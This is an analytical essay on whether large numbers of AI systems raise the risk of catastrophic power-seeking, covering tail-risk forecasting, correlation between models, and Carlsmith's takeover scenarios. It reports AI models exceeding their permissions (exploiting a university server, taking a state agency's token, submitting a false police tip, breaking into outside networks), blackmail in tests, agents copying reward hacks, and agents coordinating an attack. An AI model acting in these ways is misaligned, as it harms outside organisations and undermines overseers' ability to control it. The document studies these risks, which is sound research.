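The experiment is a rough model of one company's AI running inside 100,000 different products. From tests on 100 to 1,000 of them, the researchers forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned action in the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 products. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The advantage shrank when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the average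 error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. When the researchers averaged the model's answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

The gap was much larger for behaviour frequency, which here means the share of system prompts under which the model would choose the misaligned answer. The extreme-value forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, and those of the simpler method by more than 12,000. Jones and colleagues did not estimate aggregate risk for misaligned actions because, they reasoned, a developer can have the model always give its most likely answer.

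The paper acknowledges several limitations. Its multiple-choice questions were synthetic and fairly few, and a model's answers to them might not match what it does on an open-ended task. The largest "deployments" were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, so a developer could have tested them directly. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. They also rely on test queries and later queries coming from the same source, although in practice users find new applications and attackers adapt.

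The errors measure how well the method predicts behaviour, even when that behaviour poses no threat. Drafting a new policy for a sales department, for example, is very different from trying to disempower anyone. The experiments support one step of the some-system argument, that a model can pass every test and still misbehave predictably at a larger scale, but they do not give a value of p for dangerous power-seeking.

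Two later papers address the narrower problem of estimating the probability of failure on a single input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from unsafe versions of a model, then correct for how much less likely the original would have been to produce the same text. They can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a copy that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request and extrapolate back to the original. They tested this on requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, predicting which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The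 method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts.

Both techniques need a second model in which the bad behaviour is common. For harmful requests, such a model is easy to make by removing a model's refusals. For power-seeking, someone would first have to build a model that seeks power, and its reasons for doing so might differ from those of a model that became power-seeking by accident.

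*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) examines the errors in Jones and colleagues' method. The method usually overstates the risk, which is the safer mistake. But it can understate the risk when later use contains a rare situation with a high failure rate and the test set has no examples of it. This exception matters a good deal for the some-system premise, because a system that behaves well until it meets the right opportunity would fail this way. The paper proposes training that makes failures easier to forecast, and reports that it worked in a password game and a simple grid world.

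### Unintended actions on real systems

Rare situations with high failure rates have already caused problems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

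In the case that drew the most attention, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model offered to help because it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

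Other cases look more like attempts to gain access. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than several break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year.

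Better figures are available for those break-ins. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

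How rare such behaviour is depends almost entirely on what one divides by:

| Runs or transcripts counted | Number with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds that Anthropic searched | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 runs of Mythos 5 by the UK institute | 9 | 1 in 5 |
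| Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of its own incident | not stated | about 4 in 5 |

The figure of 141,006 comes from Fortune (2026), which reported in July on the three incidents then known. The accuracy of the first two rates also depends on how thorough the searches were. An early search missed some relevant transcripts, and in the larger search Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first pass selected.

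The first rate is so low because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no occasion to break into anything. In the rare situation that did, one particular model usually failed. The chance of misbehaviour therefore varies widely between inputs. A few dozen more exercises with the same configuration error would have added a lot to the risk, unlike a billion more requests for recipes. Wider use matters because it brings more unusual situations, but the number of inputs is a poor guide to how many of these occur.

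What a model does in a given situation still depends partly on chance. In one incident, an internal research model attacking a network identified it as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns.

Monitoring of ordinary work also shows how a low rate can produce many incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses, and unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. At a billion responses a day, rates just below those limits would mean almost 100,000 attempts and almost 2,000 transfers daily. The monitoring found no openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

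None of these models was trying to take control of anything beyond its task. The closest any came was in the earlier Mythos 5 incident. The model needed an account to upload a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to open a security company's database. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model gathered accounts and access because they were useful for something else. It is some evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit.

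Anthropic's four incidents are much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Anthropic found that in all four the model was still trying to solve the exercise it had been given. Each involved a single instance, and Anthropic saw no sign of coordination, further goals or attempts to evade oversight. None came near Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, let alone permanent control over humanity. A model whose goal is to capture a flag on a practice network has no use for that much power, and would have no reason to keep what it had gained after the exercise.

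### Small probabilities and zero

The main objection to arguing from scale is that adding systems raises the overall risk only if each has some chance of seeking power. A million systems that each have a one-in-a-million chance are a serious worry, but if training has removed the disposition, the chance stays at zero no matter how many systems there are or how often they run. On this view, defenders of the some-system premise assume the most important point, that p (the chance that a given system seeks power) is above zero, and then use large numbers to make this assumption look like a finding.

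Developers sometimes report removing a disposition. Anthropic had found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company attributes the behaviour largely to internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. If the removal was complete, someone could run the blackmail scenario on those models a million times without seeing any blackmail.

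But models that have stopped blackmailing may still have a broader disposition to misbehave. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog notes the progress on the blackmail tests but reports other misconduct in new scenarios, including altering records, hiding a change to computer code and mislabelling a transcript. Doing well on one set of scenarios can therefore leave related problems in place, though the study doesn't show that the tendency to blackmail survived. Anthropic also says that its checks on Claude Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found.

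At standard settings, a language model gives every possible next word some chance and picks among them at random, so no output has a probability of exactly zero. Jones and colleagues found small but non-zero probabilities of harmful answers for many queries, including ones the model nearly always refused. This is a weak defense against the objection, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. If the probability of failure were 10^−40 per input, a trillion inputs a day for a thousand years would leave the chance of even one failure below one in 10^22. Seeking power also takes a long series of steps that fit together. One odd word might start a model down that path, but its ordinary dispositions could stop it at any later step.

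The critic therefore needs only a p far smaller than 1/N, not a p of exactly zero. The defender needs a lower bound on p that is not far below 1/N. Pernice and Aranguri's results suggest that neither side can assume p has the value it needs. Among the harmful requests that their model refused 100 times in a row, the model complied with some at least once in 100,000 attempts and never complied with others.

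Uncertainty about whether p is zero also limits the effect of scale, because adding systems cannot raise the overall risk above the probability that p is more than zero. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that training has removed the disposition to seek power from every system, and thinks that otherwise each of a million systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeking power. If training worked, the chance of a power-seeker is zero, and if it didn't, the chance is almost 100 per cent, so the overall chance is about 10 per cent. Adding another billion systems would not raise it above 10 per cent. It would be a mistake to put the average p, one in a million, into the formula, which would give 63 per cent for the original million systems.

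Any good reason for a floor must therefore come from something other than N. One such reason would be a reliable link between minor and catastrophic misbehaviour. Seismologists can use the number of small earthquakes in a region to estimate how often large ones will occur, because the two follow a known statistical law. No comparable law connects avoiding a website's fee with trying to take over the world. Minor cases make serious ones somewhat more plausible, but extrapolating from their frequency assumes that both have the same cause.

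Better evidence comes from how much models vary. Training can remove a disposition from one model, but developers keep making new models, and training could go wrong each time. In Anthropic's simulated version of the break-in, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If one company's models can differ this much, a good result for one is limited evidence about the next, and weaker evidence still about a rival's. This is a reason to expect models to vary in how strongly they are disposed to seek power. But N is then the number of models, so the variation must be large enough to make one in every few hundred or few thousand dangerous, and nobody has measured whether it is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that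 the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

People can also undo a developer's work after a model is released. Pernice and Aranguri used a version of Qwen 3 4B from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. Anyone who can download a model's weights can try something similar, so a disposition absent from every system at release could appear later. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover someone who retrains a model to make it seize power, because that power-seeking would be intended. But someone who only wanted fewer refusals, or a more persistent assistant, could unintentionally weaken the restraints on power-seeking.

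## Why copies and similar training make systems succeed or fail together

The formula for the chance of at least one power-seeker assumes that systems are independent, but few AI systems are. Many are copies of one model, and even separately trained models tend to learn from similar data by similar methods. If the average chance that a system seeks power stays the same, a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one system does so, but more likely that many do so together.

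Copies are the extreme case. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that training gives a model a disposition to seek power in ordinary use, and a company then runs 1,000 copies of it. If training went wrong, all 1,000 copies seek power, and if it went right, none does. Therefore:

P(at least one) = P(all) = p = 0.01

If copies of a system all behave alike and the system has a 1 per cent chance of seeking power, there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy seeks power and a 99 per cent chance that none does, however many copies there are. With 1,000 independent systems that each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one seeks power is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or 99.996 per cent, and the chance that all do is 0.01^1,000, or 10^−2,000. The average number of power-seekers among 1,000 systems is ten in both cases, but with copies the actual number is always either zero or 1,000.

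### Partial correlation

Most groups of systems fall somewhere between these extremes, and statisticians often describe such groups with the beta-binomial model. The model first draws a random number θ between 0 and 1, which represents whatever the systems have in common, such as the quality of the industry's training methods. Each system then seeks power with probability θ, independently of the rest. The systems would be independent if θ were always 0.01, and they would behave like the copies above if θ were always either 0 or 1.

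In the beta-binomial model θ follows a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They determine the average probability p and the correlation ρ:

p = a / (a + b)

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The correlation ρ measures how well one system's behaviour predicts another's. If each system has probability p of seeking power, then once one has done so, the probability that a second will is p + ρ(1 − p).

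Take p = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 systems. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either p or ρ for dangerous power-seeking. A correlation of 0.5 requires a + b = 1, so a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. If the first system seeks power, the chance that the second does too jumps from 1 per cent to 50.5 per cent. Good behaviour is also informative. After n systems have behaved well, the chance that the next one seeks power is:

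a / (a + b + n) = 0.01 / (1 + n)

This is 1 per cent for the first system, half of 1 per cent for the second, and only 1 in 100,000 for the thousandth. To find the chance that none of them seeks power, multiply together each system's chance of behaving well, given that all the earlier ones did:

0.99/1 × 1.99/2 × 2.99/3 × … × 999.99/1,000 ≈ 0.928

The chance of at least one power-seeker is therefore about 7 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for independent systems. The same calculation for other correlations, with p still at 0.01, gives:

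| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that at least one of 1,000 systems seeks power | Average number that do, if any does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 139 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 555 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

Adding systems still raises the risk when the correlation ρ is 0.5, but very slowly. A million systems would have a 13 per cent chance of containing a power-seeker, and a billion would have a 19 per cent chance. It would take about 7 × 10^29 systems to make at least one power-seeker more likely than not, compared with 69 if the systems were independent.

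Strong correlation of this kind makes the typical-system and some-system premises similarly likely to be true. At ρ = 1, the probability that some system seeks power equals the probability that a randomly chosen one does, so good evidence that the typical system is safe counts equally against both premises. When correlation is weak, such as at ρ = 0.01, at least one system is very likely to seek power, but it is practically impossible that most do.

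But the figure of 7 per cent depends on the shape of the beta distribution as well as on the correlation. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes every system seek power, and that without the flaw each system still has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. The average is still about 1 per cent and the correlation about 0.5, but the chance of at least one power-seeker is now 99 per cent. So a defender of the some-system premise can accept that AI systems closely resemble one another, as long as each system's independent risk is large enough when there is no shared flaw.

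### One disposition, many situations

Copies of one model can still behave differently, mainly because they receive different inputs. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. A copy used only to correct spreadsheets may never receive such an input.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is disposed to seek power when it gets a good opportunity, and each of its 10,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting such an opportunity this year. If the model has this disposition, about ten copies will act on it. An investigator might think these copies are defective and replace them, but the replacements would have the same weights and disposition.

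In this example, the copies' dispositions are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between their conduct is very low. When one copy seeks power, the chance that another given copy does so this year rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. That low correlation assumes that opportunities arrive separately. If a flaw in widely used monitoring software gave every copy an opportunity on the same day, thousands that had always behaved well might seek power at once. Records of ordinary use could therefore make the copies look much more independent than they would be during such an event.

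### Shared base models and data

Developers often adapt an existing base model, which has already been through the long and expensive first stage of training, instead of training a new one. Products built on the same base model may then share flaws from that stage, even if they have different names and instructions. Separately trained base models can also resemble each other, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

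In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

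Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

These comparisons with random choice somewhat overstate the effect of similar training. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. This does less to explain why agreement rises steadily with accuracy, and that rise suggests that competition between developers does not guarantee much variety.

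Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how correlation reduces the chance of at least one success. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms had chosen independently, 0.75^20 of the applicants, or 0.3 per cent, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of this agreement was presumably justified, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job. Still, treating the 20 models as independent would have underestimated the share of applicants with no interviews by a factor of about 60.

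None of this gives a value of ρ for power-seeking. Two models can make the same mistake about chemistry because they were trained on the same textbooks, but respond differently to a chance to copy themselves onto another computer.

Training on another model's output might pass on dispositions more directly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect in several OpenAI models and in small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student often picked up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a check for the original trait could miss the transfer.

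A fondness for cats is very different from a desire for power. If the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, other kinds of training may not spread traits this way. But the effect is at least a possible way for a flaw in one model to reach another through data that looks harmless on inspection.

### Shared alignment methods

Developers also rely on a few methods to make models behave well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers human raters prefer. A variant called RLAIF uses another AI, guided by written principles, to judge the answers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes.

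Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared these and four other techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They conclude that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all of their weak points. Any of the three might fail if:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
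- retraining on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many other areas;
- judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing it;
- models carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

The last of these threatened six of the seven techniques. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Dung and Mai think that Scientist AI and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, avoid many of the shared problems. But both would be very expensive or perform much worse, so a company that fears falling behind has a reason to choose the same methods as its rivals, which would give its systems the same weak points.

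Dung and Mai focus mainly on the layers of protection around an AI system, where correlation does the most harm. If ten layers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and are independent, they will all fail in only one in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they will all fail 10 per cent of the time. Correlation between AI systems likewise makes catastrophe more likely if it would need many systems to seek power, but less likely if it would need only one.

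Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. They reasoned from the literature about what could go wrong and did not measure how often it happens. Two developers could also use RLHF with different raters and questions, and only one might get a badly behaved model.

Some evidence suggests that competitors' models are developing the same weakness at about the same time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes would make it harder for a developer to catch bad intentions by reading a model's reasoning.

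### Influence between running agents

All the causes so far operate before anyone turns the systems on. Once running, agents can also start to behave alike because they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this for reward hacking, which here meant cheating to pass an automated check. It used 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance, covering 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models.

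Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, such as by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

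When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that showed teammates' code from the previous round and labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents cheated less often after seeing a rejected cheat, but rejection gave little protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

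Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. On one problem, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated.

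The gap between 44 and 2 per cent probably overstates the influence of neighbours. Vaid chose where to plant one cheater per network, but the other cheating neighbours had decided to cheat themselves, perhaps for reasons that also applied to the agents around them. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of influence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model he used most, and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1.

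Influence of this kind leaves the chance of a first failure unchanged, whereas a shared flaw lowers it at a fixed p because the failures bunch together. Influence also makes further failures more likely after the first, so the average number of failures goes up. A thousand agents might therefore be independent enough that one almost certainly goes wrong, yet connected enough that many others follow. Tests of single agents would miss this, as they would have missed most of the cheating in Vaid's teams.

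The experiments do not show agents seeking power. Cheating gained them no money, computing power or access, and an agent may have copied a cheat only because honest code could not pass the test. There is also little sign of a lasting change in the agents' goals. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

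Other results suggest that such spread has limits. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. The one Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Power-seeking would also be a more obvious violation than a doctored answer in a programming exercise, so models might be less ready to copy it. The narrower lesson for power-seeking is that even among agents with the same weights and the same rule against cheating, one agent's example can make rare conduct common.

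### Hubinger's homogeneity thesis

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be *homogeneous* in their alignment. He expected nearly all the systems in use at any one time to be aligned to about the same degree, or misaligned to about the same degree. His reasons were mostly economic:

- Training the first advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies instead of training a new system for each job.
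- Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival.
- Those that did build one, such as governments that didn't want to depend on a foreign system, would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive.
- Developers would use each generation of systems to build the next, or make the next by fine-tuning the last, and so pass on its alignment.
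- By the time more reckless organisations could afford to match the first advanced system, the leading systems would be far ahead, and the reckless organisations' systems would be too weak to threaten everyone.

If Hubinger is right, a world with a few dangerous systems among thousands of safe ones is unlikely. His last reason also applies to Carlsmith's worry that one of many developers will be careless, at least while careless developers stay well behind the leaders. But if systems do succeed or fail together, it is critical that the first advanced system is aligned. Hubinger thought there might be no early warning, because deceptive systems with similar goals could wait and then all act at once.

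Several readers objected in the comments on Hubinger's essay. One expected developers to use the same algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. This reader also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but attributed this to people working to make them so. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only directs it to a particular one and is unlikely to change whether it is aligned. Another reader predicted that developers would use the same learning algorithms but train different models, since someone was bound to repeat an expensive training run after seeing it succeed. A third asked why a competitor would not skimp on alignment if the system performed just as well without it. Hubinger thought that copying the leader's alignment method would be the easiest and most cautious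 choice.

They also disagreed about whether misaligned systems would go wrong in the same way. One commenter thought that failed training would leave each system with more or less random goals. Hubinger expected similar training to favour similar mistakes, namely goals that are simpler than the intended ones but produce much the same behaviour in training. If the commenter is right, two developers' misaligned systems might have nothing in common except that their goals differ from what people want.

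Later evidence mostly supports the critics on fine-tuning. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code then misbehaved in many other areas. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later fine-tuning merely selects a task. Earlier stages of training can also make models differ. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could still adopt different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. A competitor that copied only the final stage of a successful training process might therefore not reproduce the result.

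Alignment training can also fail to carry over from one situation to another within a single model. Anthropic found that training a model on material close to a particular test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training on the reasons for good conduct, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, had wider effects. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens Hubinger's picture of a system as simply aligned or misaligned, but copies are still alike. If a model is safe in familiar situations and unsafe in an unfamiliar one, every copy is too.

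Models also differ in their conduct more than the thesis would suggest, and a disposition that one model has can be weak or missing in another. In Anthropic's simulated break-in, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action far more often than two of the company's other models did. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat led nearly all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents to cheat but none of the Claude agents. These rankings may not be stable, since Vaid notes that another group found an earlier Claude model copying its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

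Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, has since judged most current large language models to be "pretty well aligned" (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025). But he was still very worried about future models, so he evidently does not think the good behaviour of today's models guarantees that later ones will behave well.

The evidence therefore suggests that the dispositions of copies are very highly correlated, and that those of different developers' models are less correlated, though still substantially so. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that ten developers each run 100 copies of their own model, and that each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a power-seeker. The chance of at least one power-seeking model is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. In that case, at least 100 systems, a tenth of the total, would be power-seeking.

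## How many power-seeking systems a catastrophe needs

A hundred power-seeking systems out of a thousand could cause limited damage or end human control, depending on what one of them could do alone and what they could do together. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) classifies the possibilities according to which AIs would have to act and whether they would have to cooperate.

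He was examining a common saying in AI safety, that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He ties it to the moment when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a position from which an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. Before that moment, people are safe because AIs can't take over. Afterwards, they are safe only if the AIs that could take over don't choose to. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of DSA, and each needs a different premise about power-seeking:

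| Type of DSA | Which systems must seek power | Must they cooperate? | Premise it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | The one system that could take over alone | No | Some-system, provided that this system is one of the "some" |
| Coordination | Every member of a set that could win together | Yes | Some-system if a few systems hold most of the power, otherwise close to typical-system |
| Short-term correlation | Enough systems within a short period | No | Close to typical-system, plus something that sets them off at about the same time |
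| Long-term correlation | Enough systems over a long period | No | Some-system, again and again, plus a failure to correct the results |

### One system acting alone

One power-seeking system is enough for a catastrophe only if it has a unilateral decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning that it could take over on its own. Suppose that five AI systems reach this position, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of using it. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. Adding a million office assistants that could never take over does not change this figure, even if many of them try. The argument from large numbers is therefore much weaker here, because only systems that could take over count towards the total.

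"One system" can mean many running copies. Carlsmith counts AI instances as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome. By this rule, a million copies of a system are one agent if they all want to fill the Earth with solar panels, but a million agents if each cares only about its own survival. Models from two companies are separate agents even if their goals are similar, because they don't share a lineage.

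Carlsmith thinks people could prevent unilateral DSAs by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, and that they should try. This would be hard if an AI could gain power very quickly by copying or improving itself. He also notes that a DSA may emerge gradually, over a succession of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried to take power.

### Systems acting together

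A set of AIs has a coordination DSA (decisive strategic advantage) if its members are able to work together and could take over by doing so. Carlsmith expects this type to be harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to restrain others. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker, for example, might require a superhuman defender. Suppose that Agent A could take over unless Agents B, C and D opposed it. Then all four could probably take over together if they chose to and could coordinate.

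The AIs might not be able to coordinate, for instance if they can't communicate privately. Ordinary software, tools that people can verify and human effort could also help restrain them. Carlsmith still thinks that some set of AIs will probably gain a coordination DSA (decisive strategic advantage) eventually if development continues unabated.

The number of AIs that must defect depends on how many guards there are beyond those needed to stop Agent A. If any one of the three guards could stop it alone, all three would have to join the takeover, but if stopping it takes all three, Agent A needs to win over only one.

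In the summer of 2026, AI agents coordinated on a large scale without permission. Agents running at OpenAI got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the estimate of outside investigators, about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of some 1,200 that had sent one another over 70,000 files and messages (*Agent Risks and Oversight*, 2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources. The agents also debated, pressured one another and chose leaders.

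This is good evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate when nobody wants them to. But a coordination DSA also requires that they would win, and these agents came nowhere near disempowering humanity. Although 700 out of 1,200 is a majority, those 1,200 agents were already in contact with one another, so the figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's agents in general would have joined.

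### Systems acting separately

People could also lose control to AIs that never cooperate. Carlsmith imagines that Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country. Later, Agent B does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that Agent A exists. If such escapes happen often enough and people can't contain them, people could be disempowered even if the AIs are fighting each other.

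Carlsmith calls this a correlation DSA, and its danger depends on timing. If people would lose control only when every AI sought power at the same moment, the danger would be small, since that is very unlikely without coordination. If failures spread over years could still do the damage, a much looser correlation would be enough. But a longer period also gives people more time to respond. They have a better chance of dealing with Agent A if Agent B escapes six months later rather than the same week.

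Several things could make AIs seek power at around the same time. A war or natural disaster might make success more likely for many of them at once. One AI's attempt might also prompt others to act, because they hope to share the gains or fear they will be worse off if it is caught. A single power-seeker could then start a catastrophe, but only if many other systems were already disposed to join in.

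Carlsmith also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who describes a less deliberate chain of events in which a local shock makes a few automated systems fail, their failures create conditions that other systems were not trained on, and those systems fail too. One reader of the essay thought nearly simultaneous action was more plausible than Carlsmith allowed, since practically any outside event could serve as a signal for agents waiting to act.

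The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show, on a very small scale, a shared cause and a slow response. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. One took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while gathering transcripts for another purpose, so nobody could have corrected the problem that caused it during those seven months.

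### A model of the threshold

The four types don't settle how large a dangerous set would have to be. A simple model makes this explicit. Let wᵢ be system i's fraction of the world's total AI capability, so that all the fractions add up to 1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if system i seeks power to a dangerous degree and 0 if it doesn't. The share of capability that is seeking power is then:

F = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_N X_N

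Catastrophe requires the power-seeking systems' combined share of capability, F, to reach a threshold, f. Capability means whatever helps a system gain and hold power, so a system that could run a military campaign counts for far more than one that can only edit recipes. If one system's share is at least f, it has a unilateral decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

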